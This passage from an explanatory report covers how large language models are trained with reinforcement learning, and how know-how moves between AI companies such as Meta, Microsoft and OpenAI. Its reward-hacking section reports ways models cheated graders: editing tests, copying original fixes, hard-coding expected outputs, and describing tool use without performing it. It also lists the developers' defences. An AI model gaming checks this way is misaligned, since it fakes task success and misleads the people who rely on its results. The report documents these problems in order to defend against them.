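Asynchronous training can also bias the data. Short rollouts finish first, so the trainer would initially receive mostly short ones, and the model might learn a false connection between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, describes a remedy in which the system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first training step, sorts them by length and draws each batch from the full range of lengths.

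### Staleness

The trainer may update the weights several times during a long rollout, so the rollout can contain tokens generated by older versions of the model. Engineers call these tokens stale. Using them to adjust the current model becomes less reliable the more it differs from the versions that generated them.

Developers handle stale tokens in different ways. Suppose the trainer has reached version 100 and the limit is 10 versions. A rollout began under version 88 and ended under version 97, and 40 per cent of its tokens came from versions 88 and 89. Miles measures a group's staleness by its oldest token, so the group containing this rollout has a staleness of at least 12. The software drops the group, although it can put the task back in the queue. Upstage's system ignores the stale 40 per cent and trains on the rest, provided the share of fresh tokens is high enough. This saves much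 of the work that went into a long rollout.

Reflection set no fixed limit on the age of tokens, but it discarded rollouts that missed a task-specific deadline. The tokens Beam trained on were five versions old on average. The largest source of staleness was uneven progress within groups of rollouts on the same task, because a finished rollout may have to wait for the others.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* roughly measures the effect of staleness. It compares the model that generated the tokens with the one in training, using KL divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Just after a restart, when no tokens were stale, the divergence was 0.000087 nats per token. The median over the run was 0.00022, so staleness probably caused about 60 per cent of the median divergence. Training remained stable, which suggests that a model can tolerate this much staleness, at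 least with Reflection's settings.

New weights also make stored results out of date. The program that runs the model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Upstage and Reflection both paused generation while the new weights loaded. Upstage also recalculated the stored results before generation resumed. Reflection let the model finish its current turn with the old results and recalculated them at the start of the next turn. This avoided recalculating mid-turn but mixed two versions of the model within the same turn. Neither company reports comparing the two methods directly.

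### Training–inference mismatch

Even without staleness, the two sets of probabilities don't quite match, because different programs calculate them. Inference programs such as SGLang and vLLM, both open source, are built to generate text quickly for many requests at once. The trainer processes whole rollouts and also calculates gradients. The programs add numbers in different orders and may round them differently, so they can calculate different probabilities for the same token from identical weights.

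The usual correction is the importance ratio:

ρ = probability of the token in the trainer / probability in the inference program

Suppose the inference program gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the trainer gives it 0.1. The token appears in the rollouts twice as often as it would under the trainer's probabilities, so the trainer multiplies the token's effect by 0.5. For Beam, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by an average of 0.0085, including the effect of staleness, so a typical ratio was within about 1 per cent of 1.

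A few tokens can have extreme ratios. If a token's probabilities were 0.001 and 0.05, its ratio would be 50, and it could dominate the update. Truncation caps the ratio, by default at 2 in Miles. Miles can also drop tokens with extreme ratios. Upstage drops tokens whose ratios are too high or too low, but gives no measurements of how much this helps.

Truncation doesn't always work. SKT first ran RL with different 8-bit formats in the trainer and the inference program. The trainer used one scaling factor for every 32 numbers, while the inference program used one for each 128-by-128 block of weights. The reward rose, then collapsed, with or without truncation. Training was stable after SKT changed the trainer's format to match the inference program's.

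SKT needed a modified version of NVIDIA's training library to do this. The library defaulted to the first format on the newest GPUs, but vLLM supported only the second well. A newcomer who left both programs on their best-supported settings would therefore have got the combination that failed, with no error message. Some mismatches are less harmful. *Miles v0.1* also permits a 16-bit trainer with 8-bit inference, and in its tests so far, low-precision runs earned rewards close to those of 16-bit runs.

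Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks. If a token went to experts 2 and 7 during the rollout but the trainer sends it to 2 and 8, the update changes expert 8, which had nothing to do with the result, and leaves expert 7 alone. The remedy is routing replay, in which the inference program records its choices and the trainer reuses them. For a rollout of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token, the record takes up about 60 megabytes:

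32,000 × 60 × 8 × 4 bytes ≈ 61 million bytes

Reflection used routing replay for Beam and also froze the router's weights. The developers of Miles left replay off when they trained the open-weight model GLM-5.2. They suggest that replay may help less in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch. An engineer reading both accounts would still need to test whether replay helps.

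Reflection made two other changes to keep the programs consistent. During rollouts, Beam chose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 99 per cent of the probability, because one unlikely token could spoil hours of work. The trainer calculated its probabilities over the same set of tokens. Reflection also switched the last layer from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic for RL, although 16-bit had been good enough for pretraining.

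The trainer must also receive exactly the tokens that the model produced. Agent software often converts them to text and back between turns. It may slightly reformat a tool call or remove earlier reasoning, and the trainer then learns from a sequence that the model didn't produce. Miles and Upstage's system both avoid this by passing the original token IDs to the trainer.

### Sending out new weights

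An asynchronous system has to copy the model to the inference GPUs after every step or every few steps. The simplest method broadcasts all the weights to every GPU. Miles can instead have many training GPUs send each inference GPU only the weights it needs. The table shows the average time per update on H100 clusters.

| Model | Machines on each side | Broadcast | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
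| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 2 | 2.7 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| GLM-5, 744 billion | 16 | 58.3 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 32 | 53.3 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

On a single machine, direct transfer was up to 70 per cent slower than broadcasting, so an engineer who ran only a small trial could reject the method that works best at scale. If there is no fast link between the training and inference clusters, Miles can write only the changed bytes to shared storage.

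Beam's updates took 12 seconds. Inference machines passed the weights to one another to reduce the load on the trainer, and each checked its copy before using it.

### Sandboxes

Beam's main run averaged about 33 rollouts per second, and many of them needed their own sandbox. Reflection managed the sandboxes with Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning work to machines. A single Kubernetes cluster couldn't create sandboxes fast enough, so Reflection spread them over more than 20 clusters in four regions, rented from two cloud providers.

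Each task comes with an image, a package containing the operating system, tools and files it needs. Downloading the complete image for every rollout would be slow, so the software fetched parts of images as needed and kept common parts on the machines. When possible, it also sent repeated rollouts of a task to the same clusters, where some of the files might already be stored.

Sandbox isolation caused subtle bugs. Reflection first used gVisor, a program that runs between the sandbox and the machine's operating system, but some complex tasks ran differently under it. Its engineers moved those tasks to small virtual machines, which behave more like ordinary Linux computers.

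Agents often need the internet to install software, but unrestricted access would let them damage outside systems or find ways to cheat. Reflection filtered the traffic from each sandbox and redirected many software downloads to its own copies.

A sandbox crash can make good work look like a failure. Upstage's system records the cause of every failure and discards rollouts whose failure wasn't the model's fault. If more than half of a group's rollouts are left, it duplicates some of them to restore the group's size. With five valid rollouts out of eight, for example, it would duplicate three.

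### Building tasks and graders

Reflection collected several million tasks from public sources, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. To make a programming task, an AI agent took a change from a repository's history, restored the code to its state before the change, and wrote a program to set up and test the code. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

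That check doesn't guarantee a fair task. The tests might require a function name that isn't in the instructions, or pass a solution that does only half the work. Reflection used one AI judge to look for valid solutions that the tests would reject and another to look for bad solutions that the tests would accept. Where possible, the judges wrote and ran such solutions instead of only reading the code.

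For command-line tasks, a reference solution had to earn full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. Human experts checked the AI judges. The engineers also discarded tasks that a strong model never solved, which probably removed some that were hard but valid.

Small details caused errors in grading mathematics and science, even though these subjects look easier to grade. One public library for checking answers didn't recognize "sqrt(13)" as a square root. If the official answer was 3.5 m/s, an AI grader might accept 3.51 in one rollout and reject it in another. Reflection improved the checking code and rewrote questions to specify units and precision. It also removed questions whose answers were easy to guess, because they teach a model to guess.

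For tasks that change records in a database, Upstage's software first makes a change, then writes a test that checks for the result, and then writes the task's instructions. This ensures that the task is possible and that the test can detect success.

### Reward hacking

RL strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The table shows some weaknesses in graders and how developers dealt with them.

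| Weakness | How a model can exploit it | Developer's defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can edit the tests | Changes the expected results | Reflection tested solutions in a separate sandbox |
| The repository contains later versions | Copies the original fix | Reflection removed later history; Upstage removed all of it |
| The tests are incomplete | Writes code that returns only the expected outputs | Reflection had an AI judge review solutions that passed |
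| The grader accepts long answers | Includes several possible answers | Reflection limited most answers to 200 characters |
| An AI judge rewards fluent writing | Describes using a tool without doing so | SKT first checked for a valid tool call |

Reflection also built an agent to get full marks on command-line tasks without solving them properly, and discarded every task the agent beat. The engineers found other flaws by inspecting batches of tasks. In some tasks, for example, the model was supposed to study a compiled program from the outside but could take it apart instead. Other tricks appeared only during training, and Reflection removed tasks that allowed them.

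When the judge found cheating, the rollout earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. If the judge didn't respond after several tries, the software could treat the rollout as failed, so that no unchecked solution earned a reward. The engineers updated the judge's instructions during the run as Beam found new tricks. A competitor with a copy of the original graders would have lacked these later fixes, and would have needed people to watch for new tricks from its own model.

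### Beam's campaign

At its largest, the system used 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, so generating rollouts took about 80 per cent of the GPUs. The ratio of inference to training GPUs varied from 3.9 to 5.4 as the work changed. Up to 110,000 rollouts ran at once, or about 13 per inference GPU.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts more than 80 million rollouts in the twelve jobs of the main run, and more than 100 million when trial runs and the final merging of the two specialist models are included. Elsewhere, it attributes the 100 million to the four-week run itself. The 80 million figure is safer for the main run because the report specifies what that count includes.

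Separating training from inference made many failures less disruptive than in pretraining, where one fault stops everything. When an inference machine failed, the software could replace it while the trainer continued, although the failed machine's unfinished rollouts had to start again. Only about 16 per cent of failures affected the trainer and required a full restart, and Reflection saved a 14.5 TB checkpoint every two steps to limit the work lost.

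The software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without help. Engineers had to intervene in two after automatic recovery failed. Something interrupted recovery in another seven, and it is unclear from the record whether a person was involved in the last one. One fault disabled several racks at once and destroyed about 7 per cent of the groups in a batch.

The model's output could crash the trainer. In some rollouts, Beam repeated itself, and the router sent most of the repeated tokens to a few experts. The GPUs holding those experts ran out of memory, even though the rollouts were within the length limit. In another case, a change in the mix of tasks had the same effect without any repetition. The engineers learned to monitor how evenly the router spread tokens as well as rollout length.

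### Open software and what it leaves out

Most of the core software is now public. Reflection used SGLang for inference and Unicron, its Megatron-based framework, for training. Miles combines SGLang with Megatron and includes asynchronous training, routing replay and fast weight transfer. RadixArk used it to train GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, on command-line programming tasks. The run used 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, and a typical step took 263 seconds.

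This shows that a team doesn't need thousands of GPUs to run RL on a model larger than Beam. Miles might not work at the scale of Beam's training run, though, since Reflection used about 160 times as many GPUs. Miles's support for the newest low-precision formats is also still in beta, and its connections to outside sandbox services are experimental.

SKT found an older public framework, veRL, less suitable because the standard version was aimed at research on small models and could use only one copy of the model to generate rollouts. SKT wrote its own asynchronous system and divided the model differently among the GPUs, which made inference 1.6 times as fast in a test with long inputs. Poolside also uses its own library, Titan, for both pretraining and RL, and it used the Muon optimizer for both.

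Tasks are harder to get than software. Reflection used seven public collections of programming tasks but rejected the public command-line tasks it examined as too low in quality. Vendors sell good tasks at high prices. A rich developer can buy them or pay for its own generators, so the main barriers are money and time, though someone still has to recognize bad tasks. A developer also doesn't need tasks for every skill. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a period of training with no search tasks.

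A developer that started RL from Beam's weights would need harder tasks than Reflection did. Beam could reliably solve about 10 per cent of its competitive programming problems at the start of RL and about 70 per cent by the end. Most of those problems would no longer teach the model much, even if the developer had Reflection's complete set.

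## Experienced teams and the movement of know-how between companies

At every stage of training discussed so far, someone had to notice a fault and decide how to respond. Training code doesn't specify who does this work, so a developer has to organize people to do it. The operations chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection did this.

### Running a launch

Each launch had one owner, and each main area of work had a "rev captain" who tracked which changes were ready to go in. The engineers then made a release branch, a frozen copy of the code that stayed the same while colleagues kept changing the main version. They built one software image from this branch and used it for every job, debugging session and restart. Before committing the whole cluster, they ran the image at a smaller scale and compared the loss, step time and peak memory with their estimates.

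Freezing the code keeps untested changes out of a run but can also keep out a fix. The fix for Beam's expired login credentials missed the cut-off for the release branch, so the engineers had to add it mid-run.

Two people were on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts with a handover meeting between shifts. An alert went out if a failed job hadn't recovered within the expected time, or if the loss or gradients moved far from their recent average. During Beam's pretraining, each pair saw about five restarts on average. They recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook, with the time and what they had done, and later shifts searched it for similar cases.

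The people on call needed measurements less than a minute old. At first, collecting statistics on the model's health from about 6,000 GPUs took around 15 seconds, about as long as six training steps, so the engineers did it only every 100 steps. They then built a system that took about one second, which let them collect the statistics every 10 steps.

They also had a routine for moving to new machines. They trained the same model on the old and new clusters and tested whether the differences in loss averaged to zero. For this to work, they had to generate the starting weights on CPUs, because GPUs of different generations can produce different random numbers from the same seed.

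Other companies can copy most of these rules now that Reflection has published them. When to stop a run is harder to write down, and the chapter gives no rule for it. Hugging Face gave up a trillion tokens of training when it restarted SmolLM3. Restarting too readily wastes compute, but continuing to patch a flawed run may produce a flawed model, which is roughly what outside analysts think happened at Meta.

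### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta had its own weights, data, code and large clusters. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, rates two of Meta's Llama 3 models as the best open-weight models at their release in 2024. Meta's engineers had also shown with Llama 3 that they could keep a large cluster productive.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and was a disappointment. The two models that Meta released, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Meta never released the largest model, Behemoth.

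*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong with Behemoth. The account is what SemiAnalysis believes happened, and Meta has not confirmed it.

Patel and colleagues first blame chunked attention, which divides a text into blocks. In most layers, a token can draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, token 8,001 would have no access to token 8,000 in those layers. Some layers covered the whole text, but they think there were too few for a model that has to reason at length. A sliding window, which Beam uses in most of its layers, avoids the break because every token can draw on a fixed number of tokens just before it. According to them, Meta also didn't have the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem.

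Behemoth also started with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens, instead of the usual routing, which matches each token with its best experts. Expert-choice routing gives every expert the same amount of work. In training, the experts might choose from 128,000 tokens at once, but when the finished model writes, they get only one new token at a time from each conversation. Meta switched to the usual routing partway through. The analysts say such a switch is common with expert-choice models, but that it left Behemoth noticeably worse than a model trained with the usual routing throughout.

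Meta also switched data sources mid-run, from public ones such as Common Crawl to pages from its own crawler. The new pages were potentially better, but the team hadn't tested its cleaning and deduplication at that scale and struggled with both.

Patel and colleagues report that there were competing research directions and no leader to choose between them, so some design changes went into the model without proper small-scale tests.

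If this account is right, Meta's files and clusters weren't enough to make a frontier successor to Llama 3. But the company may not have lacked know-how. Sliding windows, ordinary routing and small-scale tests were public knowledge by then, and some of Meta's engineers may have argued for them and been overruled.

Experienced teams make mistakes of this kind too. While developing GPT-4.5, OpenAI's researchers measured the model's progress by testing it on the company's private code, which they thought couldn't be in the training data. Partway through, they found that some of the code was pasted from public sources. The model had memorized those passages, so part of its apparent improvement in generalization was recall.

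### Hiring and rebuilding

Meta rebuilt its AI organization in the summer of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Several of Scale's evaluation specialists also joined Meta, which addressed one of the weaknesses that Patel and colleagues had identified.

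Kan and colleagues put Meta's typical offer to a leading researcher at $200 million over four years. They cite reports that Meta had hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June, mostly from OpenAI. If all 14 had taken the typical offer, Meta would have paid them a total of about $700 million a year.

The first result was Muse Spark, in April 2026. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kan and colleagues noted that two Chinese open-weight models from about the same time beat it on most benchmarks.

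Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's staff spent nine months rebuilding the pretraining software, architecture and data. Based on a series of small models, Meta says the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate of progress that halves compute needs every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27), but Muse Spark was released only 12 months after Llama 4 Maverick. Meta was therefore probably catching up with methods that other companies already used, whether it got them from new staff or from published papers.

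Meta released three updates to Muse Spark by September and Muse Wonder in October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the new model state of the art on tasks for personal and professional agents. The table compares Meta's best score with the highest score of any model. The first two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the last comes from Artificial Analysis' current pages for Meta and Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests over time, so scores are comparable only within a row.

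| Date (2026) | Meta's best tested model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 21 |

Meta seemed to have almost caught up by September, but by November it was far behind. Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. Muse Spark 1.3 scores only 37 on the current version, which is harder, so there may already have been a gap that the older tests didn't measure. Anthropic also released a new model in the meantime, and the table leaves out Muse Wonder Full, which Artificial Analysis doesn't list.

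### What the hires can explain

Meta needed about nine months from the main wave of hiring to produce a competitive model, and about 14 to come within four points of the leader on the tests of the time. Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement learning run took about seven weeks in total. If Meta's runs were similarly short, most of the nine months was spent rebuilding software, preparing data and running experiments. This fits the idea that know-how moves with people, and that even very well-paid experts need months to put it to use in a new company.

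But Meta changed much more than its staff, and several of the other changes could also explain the recovery.

Llama 4's scores came from models that answered directly, whereas Muse Spark reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025, so Meta could have made part of the jump from 18 to 52 without hiring anyone.

Meta's computing power grew too. Early in 2025, the company was still telling investors that most of its capital spending supported its core business. By July 2026, Kan and colleagues expected Meta to have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, although they expected advertising and recommendations to use much of it.

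In May 2026, Meta also announced that about 3,000 of its existing engineers would create training data full-time by writing tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. Meta's score on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, rose from 1,371 in July to 1,631 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The timing suggests that the new tasks helped, but doesn't prove it.

Management is the hardest factor to separate from know-how. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took over recruiting himself, and Wang's laboratory put the work under one leader. Fortune reports that the reorganization left staff feeling "whiplashed", and one of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's compute team in April 2026 had left by July because of the culture in the infrastructure group. Meta also set up a second AI unit to build what an internal memo called a "data engine". According to an earlier Fortune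 article (2026), many observers saw this as a hedge in case Wang's longer-term research didn't succeed.

The failure of Llama 4 is therefore stronger evidence than the recovery. The failure suggests that a company can have the weights, the data, the code and a lot of hardware and still fall behind. The recovery shows that new people, more compute, more data and new management were enough together, but a company that had changed only its staff would be a much better test of what the people contributed.

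### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023 with no earlier models to build on. It announced a founding team of about a dozen, most of whom had worked at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and released its first model, Grok, that November. By July 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had a model that scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, three points above Meta's (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). A new company can therefore reach the leading group in about three years without inheriting weights or code. But xAI had veterans from the start and soon had one of the world's largest clusters, so its success is weak evidence of how a team would do without either.

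DeepSeek is a better test of that. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

This counts against the idea that a team has to recruit from the leading American laboratories. Even the quarter with American experience may not have learned much about frontier training there, because very few American institutions do it. But a few well-placed people can teach many others, and a list of employers doesn't show who taught whom.

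DeepSeek's staff had a lot of practice before V3, having trained several smaller models. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already built a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs. It could also read what other developers had published. The Australian group that reproduced the Russian sapphire measurements also worked independently. Contact with experienced people seems to save time, but a capable group with enough equipment can learn by doing the work.

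### Leaks through people

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate how feasible 44 routes to an AI company's algorithmic insights would be for attackers of different strengths. The experts were most concerned about human channels, such as employees' casual remarks. They judged leaks through former employees feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000.

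The panel had more expertise in security than in AI. Three participants specialized in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The ratings also measure how easily information could get out, not how much a rival could do with it.

In the same study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, which is a counterpoint to the argument about tacit knowledge. A custom training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but someone could explain the attention mechanism behind modern language models in a conversation. A rival with a good team could use an idea like that without hiring anyone. A researcher who changes jobs brings both compact ideas and practised skill, and Meta's results can't show which mattered more.

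Keeping ideas inside a company would also disrupt its work. The strictest protections in the study include bans on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site housing. They would stop anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine results from several. The experts mostly agreed on how disruptive such measures would be, but disagreed on whether the extra security was worth it.

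### The Ding case

Engineers who change jobs can generally take their skills with them, but not their employer's confidential files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, the stolen files described the chips and systems in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files covered the infrastructure for training models, not the weights of any model.

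Ding had founded an AI company in China while still employed at Google, and prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could copy and improve on Google's platform. He evidently expected the know-how to be worth money. The jury had to decide whether he had stolen trade secrets, not whether the files were enough to build a working system. Ding had worked on software for Google's data centres, so even if his company had succeeded, it would be hard to tell how much it owed to the documents and how much to his experience.

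## Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and the training of its own

Microsoft has a licence to the technology behind OpenAI's frontier models, so it can study them legally. It is also OpenAI's largest outside investor, sells the models through its Azure cloud service, and can afford as many chips as almost any company. This makes it the closest public case to a fair test of what a group can do with another developer's weights, although the contract between the two companies makes the result hard to interpret.

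### What Microsoft could see

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. Within three months he was studying the algorithms behind OpenAI models such as GPT-4, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024). People familiar with the deal told Semafor that Microsoft had rights to the products OpenAI had launched, but not to its secret research projects. But Microsoft often saw products long before launch because the two companies prepared them together. Some Microsoft engineers knew OpenAI's algorithms well because they had helped build the computing systems OpenAI used to train its models.

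Microsoft (2025) said in January that it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), including models and infrastructure, in products such as its assistant Copilot. The two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary that divides the IP into two categories.

| Type of IP | What it covers | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP | Confidential methods for developing models and systems, and models meant only for research or internal use | Through 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that comes sooner |
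| Other IP | Architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, data-centre hardware and software | Through 2032 for models and products |

The companies thus treated the methods for making a model as a separate asset from the model, much as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do in their RAND study. From 2031 at the latest, Microsoft could keep running, examining and fine-tuning OpenAI's models for two years without the right to learn how OpenAI made them. OpenAI's summary doesn't put pretraining code or training data in either category, though "confidential methods" would naturally include at least some of the code.

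The split shows that OpenAI thought its methods worth protecting separately, but not how valuable they are. Microsoft is entitled to both the methods and the weights until its research rights end, so its difficulties aren't clear evidence of what happens to a company that has only the weights.

The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence for models and products through 2032 but that the licence was no longer exclusive. Microsoft didn't mention research IP in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the terms covering it changed.

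### The dispute over o1

A right to confidential methods is only useful if the other company explains them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. The Information reported that Suleyman asked OpenAI staff on a video call that autumn to explain how o1 worked, and that he was annoyed OpenAI hadn't given Microsoft documentation of how it got the model to think before answering.

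The account comes from someone who was on the call and from Microsoft employees who heard about it later, so it probably reflects Microsoft's side. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* adds that Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was breaking its contract, and raised the issue with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief. Microsoft's teams reportedly struggled to understand chain-of-thought reasoning because OpenAI was selective about what it shared.

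Microsoft didn't need the documentation to use o1, which it had added to Copilot by February 2025 (Day, 2025, *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's*). Using a reasoning model reveals little about the tasks, graders and reward rules used to train it, and the weights don't contain them either. The episode is the most direct evidence in this case that a company can have a frontier model without knowing how to make one like it.

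But Suleyman was asking for a document that someone at OpenAI could presumably have written, so Microsoft was at least partly missing a secret rather than a skill. The secret didn't last long, because DeepSeek published its own method within months, along with the weights of its R1 model. Microsoft then post-trained its own version of R1, which systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* lists among the company's early MAI models. So for a time, a Chinese competitor's open release was a better starting point for Microsoft than its licence from OpenAI.

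### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Base-2

Suleyman's team was experienced. He had arrived with Karén Simonyan and other researchers from Inflection, his chatbot start-up. By March 2025, Day reported, an unnamed source had told Bloomberg that Microsoft's models had produced test results competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Microsoft was also developing reasoning models.

In August 2025 Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, released MAI-1-preview, the first language model it had trained from start to finish. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100 GPUs, nearly as many as Meta had used for the largest Llama 3 model. Briefly's *Microsoft to spend heavily to build its own AI chip cluster* reports that the model ranked 24th on an industry leaderboard about a month later, and that Microsoft recognized it needed larger clusters for frontier training.

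MAI-Thinking-1, the division's first reasoning model trained from scratch, followed on 2 June 2026. It has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them per token. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that it matched leading models on important software engineering benchmarks and that people preferred it to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. Microsoft launched six other models the same day, but The Stack pointed out that five of the seven were updates to existing Microsoft models.

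Microsoft pretrained a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, in August and September 2026 and announced it on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 80 billion of them active. The run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 GPUs, or about 14.6 million GPU-hours, roughly four and a half times as many as Beam's pretraining took.

On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models, including two for coding, one for cybersecurity and one for images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) mostly advertises their value for money. MAI Code 2, for example, reaches 98 per cent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for general reasoning.

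### What Microsoft had to build

Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's architecture, weights and fine-tuning code, but Microsoft's engineers describe building nearly the whole training system themselves. The abstract of the MAI-Thinking-1 technical report, reprinted in New Savanna's *Microsoft AI builds a “hill-climbing” machine* (2026), attributes progress in AI to the ability to keep improving models rather than to any single model. The "machine" in the title is the system for making those improvements, which includes a method for choosing pretraining designs at small scale and the infrastructure for long reinforcement learning runs.

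Microsoft also processed all of its training data in-house, according to its technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026). For pretraining, the engineers used no open training datasets and no text written by language models, and they tried to remove AI-generated text from what they collected. They trained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in midtraining. By the usual approximation, pretraining took 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations, about twice as many as Beam's.

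Microsoft also wrote its own training framework, YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"). According to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese notes on the report, YOLO is based on the public library PyTorch and covers every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It splits the model across GPUs, loads data, saves checkpoints and includes custom kernels for 8-bit arithmetic. It can also repeat a calculation exactly, which helps engineers find faulty chips.

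MAI-Base-2 needed more engineering. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* summarizes an article that Microsoft published with the announcement. The engineers raised the utilization of the expert layers from 24 to 35 per cent by changing how they managed memory and divided work among the experts. The same calculations therefore took about 31 per cent less time, which made it practical to use experts in every layer. The engineers also switched to the Muon optimizer and adapted it to reduce traffic between GPUs. DeepSeek, Poolside and the TeleChat team had each solved that problem and described their solutions in public, so Microsoft didn't need OpenAI's help with it.

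In November Microsoft described Rocket, another in-house system, which runs reinforcement learning over long periods. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reports that Microsoft used it on MAI-Base-2 and that the resulting model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6

At a staff meeting on 15 October, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Business Insider obtained his remarks, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

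Five weeks later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suleyman replied publicly the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test text, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. The table combines these scores with the OpenAI figures in Faisal (2026), *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better.

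| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 |
| OpenAI model behind recent mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 |

If the logarithm is natural, MAI-Base-1 typically gave the right token a probability of about 42 per cent, MAI-Base-2 about 44 per cent and OpenAI's best model about 47 per cent.

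Suleyman said publicly only that MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, a weaker claim than the one he had made to his staff. The two statements may rest on different tests. OpenAI's test text could also favour OpenAI's models, if it resembles the data they trained on. In both statements, Microsoft was comparing its model with one that OpenAI had already overtaken. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, and must have pretrained it earlier.

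The scores compare only base models, so they don't reflect post-training, where a company without OpenAI's methods for reasoning and tool use might be further behind.

### The contract as an explanation for the delay

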